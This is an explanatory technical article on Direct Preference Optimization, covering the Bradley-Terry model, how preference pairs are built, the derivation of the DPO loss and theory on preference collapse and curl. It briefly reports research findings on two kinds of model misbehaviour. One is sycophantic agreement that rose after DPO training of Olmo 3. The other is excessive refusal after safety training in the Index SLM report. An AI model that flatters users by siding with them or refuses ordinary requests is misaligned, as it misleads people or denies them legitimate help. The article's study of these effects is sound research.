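# Direct Preference Optimization and the Bradley-Terry assumption: how the choice of preference pairs biases what a model learns

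## Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example has a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one someone preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many developers of chat models have since adopted it.

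A comparison records only which of two responses won. To learn from many such comparisons, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score and uses the difference between two scores to determine how often one response beats the other. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO with unlimited data produces the same trained model regardless of which responses developers compare, if and only if preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The proof assumes that every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison. When preferences depart from Bradley-Terry, the choice of pairs affects the trained model in a way that more data does not remove.

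### How a preference dataset is made

A *policy* is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. DPO trains one policy and keeps a second, the *reference policy*, fixed. The reference policy is usually the same model before preference training, and the training objective penalises the trained policy for moving away from it. A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks the preferred response as *chosen* and the other as *rejected*.

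The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese language models, divides the process of producing preference pairs into four stages: selecting prompts, generating responses, annotating them and constructing pairs. Developers' choices at every stage shape the data.

Prompts often come from data already at hand. The Japanese LLM-jp project took most of its prompts at random from the data it had used for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). The mix of tasks varies a lot between datasets. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the prompts in several open DPO datasets. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer but 38% of TuluDPO, and mathematics made up 29% of ORPO but 17% of TuluDPO. Role play,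 editing and brainstorming each made up a few percent at most, so what a model learns about those tasks must largely carry over from preferences about other things.

Developers next draw the responses to be compared from a *sampling distribution*, written μ. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, μ is the reference policy. LLM-jp likewise drew four responses per prompt from the model it was about to train. The TeleChat2 developers drew theirs from a pool of open and proprietary models of different sizes and families, so their μ is a mixture of models. Opinion on the best source has changed. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts that the datasets of late 2024 seemed to show a need for at least some responses from the model in training, while the developers of several 2025 models held that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters more than their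 source.

The rule for forming pairs determines which responses enter the training data. Four responses allow six pairs, and LLM-jp kept only the one that sets the highest-scoring response against the lowest, or two pairs when several responses tied for last place. For ordinary prompts, it also required the best response to score above 6 out of 10 and to lead the lowest by at least 2 points. It dropped pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. The widely used binarised version of UltraFeedback also chooses the highest-scoring of four responses, but, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, it picks the rejected one at random from the other three. A middling response can therefore enter the UltraFeedback data as a rejected response, whereas LLM-jp's rule normally excludes it.

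The last choice is who labels the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had human annotators in mind. According to Lambert, most popular DPO datasets now rely on an AI judge, and such judges are known to favour long responses and responses that resemble their own. The judge need not compare the two responses directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects a pair first, then has a language model rate each response separately from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The response with the higher average is preferred. LLM-jp scored the responses first and used the scores to decide which ones to pair. In both cases, the pair passed to DPO records which response scored higher but not by how much.

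Some preference datasets are built without a judge to compare responses. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model, the developers took every chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and every rejected response from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, presuming that the larger model writes better answers. They also filtered the chosen responses to remove unwanted topics and mentions of other developers' models. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that they left the rejected responses unfiltered because a faulty one may provide a useful contrast. As a result, any content the filter catches can appear only in rejected responses.

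Djuhera and colleagues compared the labels in five open preference datasets with scores from a separate reward model, a network trained to predict preferences. In four of the datasets, the scores matched the labels on only 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the disagreements are not all labelling errors, but they show that two reasonable ways of labelling the same pairs can produce noticeably different datasets.

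### The formula

The *preference probability* of one response over another is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a counterpart that needs no annotator: the share of comparisons between two responses to a prompt in which the first is labeled "chosen". The paper separates this from the *comparison distribution*, which describes how often the two responses are compared, regardless of which is chosen. The distinction is useful because developers control the comparison distribution directly, while they usually hope that the preference probability reflects people's views. In a dataset like Olmo 3's, the preference probability reflects which of two models was more likely to write the text.

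Bradley-Terry ties all the preference probabilities for a prompt together. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), which in this field goes by the name *reward*, and that

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its inverse is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the formula means that the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference of their scores.

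If responses A, B and C have scores of 2.1, 1.0 and 0.3, then A scores 1.1 higher than B. Since σ(1.1) is about 0.75, three in four annotators should prefer A to B. B scores 0.7 higher than C, so about 67% should prefer B to C, which is odds of two to one.

Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, because the formula contains only differences between scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in the statistical survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that one must therefore fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. For language models, Rafailov and colleagues show that one can even add a different constant for each prompt without changing any preference probability. A reward of 2.1 for a poem and 1.0 for a proof, written in response to different prompts, therefore does not mean that the poem is better.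 Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. Doubling the scores of A and B, for example, would raise A's share from 75% to 90%.

In an older form of the same model, each response has a positive strength γ = e^r, and the probability that the first beats the second is its share of their combined strength, γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote it this way in 1929 to rate chess players from tournament results, and he called the quantities *Spielstärken* (playing strengths). His work had little following. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a gap of about a quarter of a century in which paired comparison hardly developed, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about how people choose, and some writers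 call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

### What the model assumes

Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could have any preference probability. Bradley-Terry describes all 45 probabilities with ten scores, only nine of which are free once the zero point is fixed. Fang and colleagues point out that, in general, the model uses n − 1 numbers to describe n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. The model is attractive because it needs so few numbers, but it can also go wrong for that reason, since the other 36 probabilities are predictions that people's actual choices may contradict.

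The first assumption is that each response has one score, the same for everyone. Annotators can still disagree. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), the formula gives the probability that a random individual prefers one option to another. A value of 75% could mean that three people in four firmly prefer A and the fourth firmly prefers B, or that one wavering person picks A three times in four. A single preference probability is not enough to distinguish these cases, and the model treats both as random variation around a common score.

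The scatter must also have a particular shape. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what this means for annotation. Each annotator perceives the score of a response with some personal error and picks the response that seems better:

y₁ wins if r(x, y₁) + ε₁ > r(x, y₂) + ε₂.

The result then depends on the distribution of the errors. Suppose they are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). The derivation, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to work from the 1960s, takes three steps.

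1. The perceived value of the first response has probability density γ₁e^(−v) exp(−γ₁e^(−v)) at the point v, where γ₁ is its strength.
2. The perceived value of the second response falls below v with probability exp(−γ₂e^(−v)).
3. The first response wins if both things happen for some v, so one multiplies the two expressions and integrates over all v:

∫ γ₁e^(−v) exp(−(γ₁ + γ₂)e^(−v)) dv = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂).

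That is the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of strengths. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, and the σ in the formula is its cumulative distribution function.

One justification for assuming Gumbel errors comes from psychology. If a sensation is the strongest of a great many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards the Gumbel under common conditions, whereas the average of those stimuli tends towards a normal distribution. Normal errors lead to a rival model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Hamilton and colleagues remark that the two models usually fit data very similarly, so the exact curve is probably the least worrying of the assumptions.

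The assumptions that errors are independent and equally spread look more doubtful. An annotator who likes bullet points will overrate every response that has them, so the errors on two such responses rise together. The formula also assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison. If errors are twice as large for poems as for proofs, the score difference in the formula is effectively halved for poems, and the same difference in quality produces a smaller difference in reward between two poems than between two proofs.

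Another assumption, Luce's axiom, is that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. The standard objection is the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a probability of one third. One would expect the traveller still to drive half the time. The problem is relevant to preference training even though annotators compare only two responses at a time, because a trained model chooses among all possible responses, and many of those are near copies of one another.

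Finally, odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the example above, the odds are three to one for A against B and two to one for B against C, so Bradley-Terry requires odds of six to one for A against C, or a probability of about 86%. This is a much stronger requirement than A beating C. If annotators preferred A to C only 70% of the time, the ranking would still be consistent, but the model would be wrong. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the whole model can be derived from this rule if it holds for every three responses.

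Fang and colleagues observe that the usual statistical theory also makes an assumption that is not in the formula: the choice of which items to compare is independent of their strengths. A tournament in which everyone plays everyone satisfies this because every pair is compared, but LLM-jp's rule of pairing the best-scored response with the worst violates it because the scores determine which responses are compared.

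### From scores to a trained model

Zermelo could estimate each chess player's strength from game results because each player had met many opponents. Rankings of whole chatbots also draw on many comparisons per model. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena with 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons. In preference data for training, however, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 results, too few to estimate N separate scores. Developers therefore train a neural network to compute the score from the text of the prompt and response. Training on one pair also changes the network's scores for similar texts, including responses that nobody compared.

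The older way of using such a network is *two-stage RLHF*, which starts from a supervised fine-tuned model. In the first stage, developers draw pairs of responses from that model, collect labels and fit a reward model r by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which makes the observed labels as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. In the second stage, they train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the average reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was trained, and without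 the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. DPO keeps this objective and the Bradley-Terry assumption but drops the separate reward model, computing the reward from the policy's own probabilities.

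## How DPO turns Bradley-Terry into a training loss

In symbols, the objective that DPO shares with two-stage RLHF is to find, for a given reward r, the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

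The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is large when the policy often writes responses that the reference policy would hardly ever write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning by using the known result that this objective has an exact solution.

### The best policy for a given reward

The solution takes four steps, all for a fixed prompt x.

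1. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].
2. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the quantity to minimise is the average of log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].
3. The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one. Call the result q. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x).
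4. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore q:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. In the earlier example, annotators prefer response A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, so the values of e^r for A, B and C are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1. If β is 1 and the reference policy produces the three responses 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.6 in every case. The optimal policy therefore produces each response a third of the time, which is a large increase for A and a decrease for C.

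We cannot use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size of the Llama models as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows more than 10^450 different responses of 100 tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

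r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. It needs only the probabilities that two language models assign to one response, and both are easy to compute. The second term is still intractable, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels:

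P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π* and to choose its weights θ so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. The DPO loss is the average over preference pairs of

−log σ(β log [π_θ(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π_θ(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)]).

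The DPO loss is the loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, except that the implicit reward replaces the reward model. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under both the policy being trained and the reference policy. Training doesn't require sampling new responses. Because the reference policy never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities beforehand, and Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory use.

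Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO optimizes the objective it was derived from. They trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the known reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO obtained more reward than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO was given the true reward. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

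### What the gradient does

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient. For one pair, the update to the weights points in the direction

β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) · [∇ log π_θ(chosen | x) − ∇ log π_θ(rejected | x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it controls how hard. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, both implicit rewards are zero, and the factor σ(0) is one half for every pair. It approaches 1 where the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round by a wide margin and 0 where it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

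The weighting also lets the model learn a preference probability from individual labels. Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour A and 40% favour B, and let m be A's implicit reward minus B's. The labels for A push m up with strength 0.6 · σ(−m), and the labels for B push it down with strength 0.4 · σ(m). The two balance when m = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is the log-odds of the preference. If every label favours A, nothing pushes m down, so there is no finite balance point and m keeps growing for as long as training continues.

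The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both responses less probable, if the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

### Where the assumptions enter

The exact solution and its inversion hold for any reward function, whether or not anyone's preferences follow it. The Bradley-Terry assumption enters when DPO applies σ to the difference between two rewards and treats the result as a preference probability. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as an ordinary classifier that receives a prompt and two responses and predicts which response won. A classifier free to output any number for any pair would minimize the loss by outputting the log-odds of each preference. DPO's classifier can output only differences between scores,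 so it can reach that minimum only when the log-odds are differences between scores, which is what the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Step 4 of the derivation sets π equal to q, which adds a second assumption, that the policy can represent any distribution. Xiao and colleagues state this as a working hypothesis, along with the hypothesis that training finds the global optimum. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is, up to a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward of some policy. But a given network may not be able to represent that policy, in which case DPO cannot use that network to express the reward either.

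The third concerns coverage, and it arises when an average over a dataset replaces knowledge of all preferences. The loss includes only the responses in the pairs, so it constrains the implicit reward only for those. The reward for other responses depends on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues propose drawing both responses from the reference policy, which gives every response that policy can produce some chance of being compared. Their own experiments departed from this. The summary preferences concerned the output of a different, similarly trained model. The dialogue data came from an unknown model, so they fine-tuned another model on the chosen responses to get a reference policy closer to the data.

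### What a perfectly trained policy reproduces

Even if all three assumptions hold and the data are unlimited, saying that the trained model has learned "the true preference distribution" is ambiguous. Annotators supply a preference probability for each pair, but these pairwise probabilities are not yet a distribution over responses. Xiao and colleagues construct one by giving each response a probability proportional to e^r. They call a policy with these probabilities *preference matching*, since its odds of writing one response rather than another equal the odds that an annotator prefers it. DPO's optimum is different because it also depends on the reference policy and β.

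The case of two responses is easy to work out. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the odds are 1.5 and the rewards differ by log 1.5. At the optimum,

odds of writing A = (reference policy's odds of A) × 1.5^(1/β).

With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the policy writes A 60% of the time, matching the annotators. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of A are 1.5^10, or about 58 to one, and the policy writes A about 98% of the time. The table gives A's share for other settings.

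| β | Reference writes A 50% of the time | Reference writes A 20% of the time | Reference writes A 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 21% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 37% |

Every policy in the table has the same implicit reward difference, log 1.5, and achieves the lowest possible DPO loss for its setting. The objective favors the sharpening at β = 0.1 because going from an even split to always writing A raises the average reward by about 0.20, while the penalty is at most 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07.

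Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this mismatch *preference collapse*, though they use the term for the effect of a lopsided reference policy, not of a small β. If the reference policy almost never generates one of two responses, the optimal policy at β = 1 almost never generates it either, no matter how many people prefer it. They show that this happens even with a perfect reward model, and that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same family does not prevent it.

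Reference policies commonly favor one response in a pair heavily. When two responses per prompt were sampled from Llama-2-7B and from the smaller OPT-1.3B, the reference policy's share for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. Length is a likely reason, because the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token. A longer response is therefore usually far less probable than a shorter one, regardless of quality.

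Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, −log π(y | x), and they prove that this form, up to terms that do not affect the solution, is the only one that yields a preference-matching policy. Used alone, the bonus ruined the text of OPT-1.3B, raising its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) from about 7 to more than 2,300. A version that applies the bonus only to responses the reference policy finds reasonably probable did better. With β = 1, it cut the divergence between policy and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The average response on Llama also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. These runs used two-stage RLHF rather than DPO and measured agreement with a reward model, not with people. The algebra also applies to DPO because the two methods share an optimum.

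Whether a model should match preferences is a separate question. Rafailov and colleagues remark that nobody wants a model to assert a misconception in half of its answers just because half of all people believe it. Xiao and colleagues likewise want a model to match preferences only when a question has no single correct answer. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two requirements for any evaluation of a model. If a model always gives the same response, its score must rise with the probability that annotators prefer that response. The score of a mixture of two models must be the weighted average of their separate scores. They prove that only a *win rate* meets both requirements. A win rate here is the model's average chance of beating a chosen opponent, possibly after an increasing function has rescaled the preference probabilities.

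A preference-matching policy does not maximise win rate. Against an opponent that writes A and B equally often, a model that writes A 60% of the time wins 51% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while one that always writes A wins 55%. The near-certainty that comes with a small β is therefore close to ideal for win rate but a serious distortion if the goal is to match preferences. Neither win rate nor preference matching shows by itself whether DPO has learned the preferences correctly. Checking that requires comparing differences in implicit reward with the log-odds of the annotators' preferences. This comparison gives the same result for every reference policy and every β in the table.

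### Why the preferred response is often the less probable one

Models trained with DPO often fail to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones, although people often describe this as what DPO trains them to do. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model assigns the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they examined scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, two widely used open models, both scored 42% on one validation set, which is below chance. After correction for length, they scored 54% and 53%. Llama 2 7B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, scored 40% before the correction and 53% after.

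Part of the explanation is that DPO compares ratios of policy to reference probability, whereas ranking accuracy compares the policy's raw probabilities. In the bottom right cell of the table, DPO has multiplied the odds of the preferred response by 58 and reached its optimum, yet the model still writes the other response more often, so ranking accuracy counts the pair as a failure. Wills and colleagues propose measuring the share of preferences for which training shifted the odds towards the preferred response, which fits the loss better. They show that a policy whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest achievable by any classifier comes within √(2ε) of the highest possible score on this measure. An excess loss of 0.005, for example, puts the score at most 10 percentage points below the maximum. The guarantee covers only the direction of the shift, not whether the model writes better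 answers.

Ratios do not explain the whole shortfall, however. Chen and colleagues also calculated the ranking accuracy each model would have at the exact optimum. For the two DPO models, the median over a range of β values was 99%, or 97 to 98% with the length correction. These figures are probably too high, because where all raters agreed, the calculation sets the preference probability just below 1, which is strong enough to outweigh almost any reference policy. Even so, the gap of more than 50 points suggests that real training stops far from the optimum.

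They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a public dataset of dialogues and tracked the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs when validation loss was lowest, after which the model began to overfit. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs already ranked correctly.

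They prove a condition that explains why corrections are rare. If the reference policy assigns the rejected response e^c times the probability of the chosen one, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). Training starts from a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss must fall to 0.31, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%. With c = 50, which a difference in length can easily produce, the loss must fall below 0.007, a predicted preference of over 99%. If only 60% of annotators prefer the chosen response, a policy that reached that point would greatly overstate their preference.

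It is less clear how much low ranking accuracy matters. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice than accuracy on ratios, because users receive samples from the policy itself, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Zhang and Ranganath object that ranking accuracy gives weight to pairs the model might never write. Win rates also give some reason for caution. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but once the model had moved far from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

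### DPO in recent training recipes

DPO is now usually one stage among several. *Olmo 3* places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Its developers treat DPO more as a way to improve reasoning through contrast than as a way to convey human values. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data for this stage include 125,000 pairs that set a large model's response against a small model's, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user to please, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the large-against-small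 pairs alone, so the choice of pairs affected the model's behaviour even though the loss was the same.

Some developers stay close to the original DPO method. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one pass over more than 100,000 pairs, with β = 0.1, to improve writing, instruction following and safety. For safety, the developers first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses, but the model refused too often and lost other abilities. They avoided both problems by using refusals that the model itself wrote under a suitable instruction.

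Mistral uses an online variant of DPO for its small models. *Ministral 3* (2026) samples two responses at a time from the current policy and uses a separate reward model to estimate the probability that each is the better one. The loss then weights both possible labels by these probabilities, so a single pair can represent a 60% preference without labels from many annotators. Mistral's developers found that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. They apply it after supervised fine-tuning in the instruction-following models and after reinforcement learning in the reasoning models.

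Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, adds three model families from 2025 that used DPO. SmolLM3 used it on reasoning traces, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined it with a related loss in one offline stage, and Liquid AI's LFM2 used a length-normalised form before a final round of reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Other developers skip preference pairs altogether. Mellum 2, for example, went straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning because a program could check the answer to every prompt in its training data (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

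## When pairwise preferences fit a single score

One can tell whether a set of preference probabilities fits Bradley-Terry without training anything. Write ℓ(i, j) for the log-odds that response i beats response j. If every response has a score, then ℓ(i, j) = r(i) − r(j), and for any three responses

ℓ(1, 2) + ℓ(2, 3) + ℓ(3, 1) = 0,

because each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

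This is the rule that odds multiply along a chain, in logarithmic form. I. J. Good showed that the converse also holds, and Wills and colleagues prove it in one step. They choose any response, call it 0, and define the score of every other response as its log-odds against 0. If the sum around the triangle i, j, 0 is zero, then ℓ(i, j) is the difference of two scores, ℓ(i, 0) − ℓ(j, 0). Ten responses form 120 triangles, but only the 36 that contain response 0 need checking. These correspond to the 36 probabilities that Bradley-Terry predicts rather than fits.

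### A consistent order that fails the test

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, with these preference probabilities:

| | beats 1 | beats 2 | beats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Response 2 | 0.4 | – | 0.9 |
| Response 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |

Ordinary preferences could produce these numbers. Response 1 might be a short answer and the other two long ones, with an obvious mistake in response 3. If 60% of annotators want a short answer, 40% want a long one, and nearly everyone sees the mistake, their choices would give this table. The majority preferences are also consistent, since 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 1 beats 3.

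Bradley-Terry still cannot fit these preferences. The odds are 1.5 to one for 1 over 2 and nine to one for 2 over 3, so under the model the odds for 1 over 3 must be 13.5 to one, a probability of about 0.93. The actual probability is 0.6. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.405 + 2.197 − 0.405 = 2.197. Wills and colleagues call this sum the *curl*, a term from the mathematics of flows on networks.

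A different noise distribution would not help. Thurstone's model, for example, has normal errors and would require 1 to beat 3 with probability about 0.94. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a condition that holds for every model in which each response has one score and the noise is independent and identically distributed. Under this condition, called *strong stochastic transitivity*, the probability that 1 beats 3 must be at least the larger of the other two probabilities, here 0.9. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for Bradley-Terry, since 0.91 would satisfy it but still be too low.

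The more familiar failure is a rock-paper-scissors cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, which is slightly less than the sum in the table above, even though no ranking fits these preferences. This is because curl measures how far preferences depart from Bradley-Terry, not how far they depart from a ranking.

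If we collect one independent label for each side of a triangle, the curl is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible cycles. In the table's example, the labels form the cycle "1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 21.6%, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 2.4%. The first is nine times as likely, so the curl is log 9, or 2.197. Bradley-Terry holds when the two cycles are equally likely, even if their probability is not zero. Responses A, B and C from the earlier sections, with odds of three to one, two to one and six to one, fit the model perfectly, yet single labels on them form a cycle one time in seven, so a few contradictory labels in a dataset are not evidence against the model.

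### An error that a larger network does not remove

Wills and colleagues define the *triangle-curl* as the average squared curl over a population of prompts, with three responses drawn at random for each prompt. It is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley-Terry, apart from cases of probability zero. They then split the log-odds into two parts. The first is the set of score differences closest to the log-odds, in which a response's score is its average log-odds against a random opponent. The second is a remainder that no scores can express, and its mean square is one third of the triangle-curl.

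Their main bound concerns the *excess loss*, the amount by which the DPO loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every preference probability. For the best model in a given class,

excess loss ≤ (1/8) × (mean squared error in approximating the score differences) + (1/24) × (triangle-curl).

They show that, for a standard type of neural network, the first term shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The second term does not change, because it depends only on the preferences and on which responses one draws. Limited data adds a further term for estimation error, which more data can reduce.

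The bound can be close to the actual excess loss, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. If the three responses are equally likely, a random triple contains all three with probability 2/9, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 × 2.08², or 0.96, and the bound is 0.040. By symmetry, the best scores are all equal, which gives every pair a predicted probability of one half. The excess loss is then 0.038, counting draws that pair a response with itself.

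To prove that some error must remain, which an upper bound cannot do, Wills and colleagues add a lower bound of (δ²/6) × (triangle-curl). It requires both the true and the predicted probabilities to stay between δ and 1 − δ, and they keep the predicted ones in that range by clipping the scores. In the example with the consistent order, δ can be almost 0.1, and the two bounds place the unavoidable loss between about 0.002 and 0.045. The theory also excludes unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

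Dong and colleagues argue that a richer network can make the fit worse. If a reward model represents two responses identically, it must give them the same score, and any preference cycle that depends on the difference between them is hidden. A finer representation lowers one part of the excess loss because it discards less information, but it can raise another part because it exposes more inconsistent comparisons. They extend the analysis to DPO. In experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The increase beyond that level probably reflects how they fitted the rewards, since a reward function need not use the added detail and the best achievable loss therefore cannot rise.

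Developers can rarely apply the triangle test to their own data, because responses that appear in only one comparison form no triangles. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of triangle-curl to future work.

### Data that fit by construction

Some preference datasets are certain to pass the test whatever people think. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for data in which, given the prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. The pair then has y as chosen and y′ as rejected with probability p₊(y) p₋(y′), and the other way round with probability p₊(y′) p₋(y). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the data favour y:

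[p₊(y) / p₋(y)] ÷ [p₊(y′) / p₋(y′)].

This is a ratio of two strengths, so Bradley-Terry holds exactly with the score log [p₊(y) / p₋(y)].

The large-against-small pairs for Olmo 3 have this form, and filtering the chosen responses only changes p₊. A rule that drops pairs without regard to which response won, such as a limit on the ratio of their lengths, cancels out of the odds. The reward that DPO fits to such pairs measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given text. Putting it into the formula for the optimal policy gives

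π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]^(1/β).

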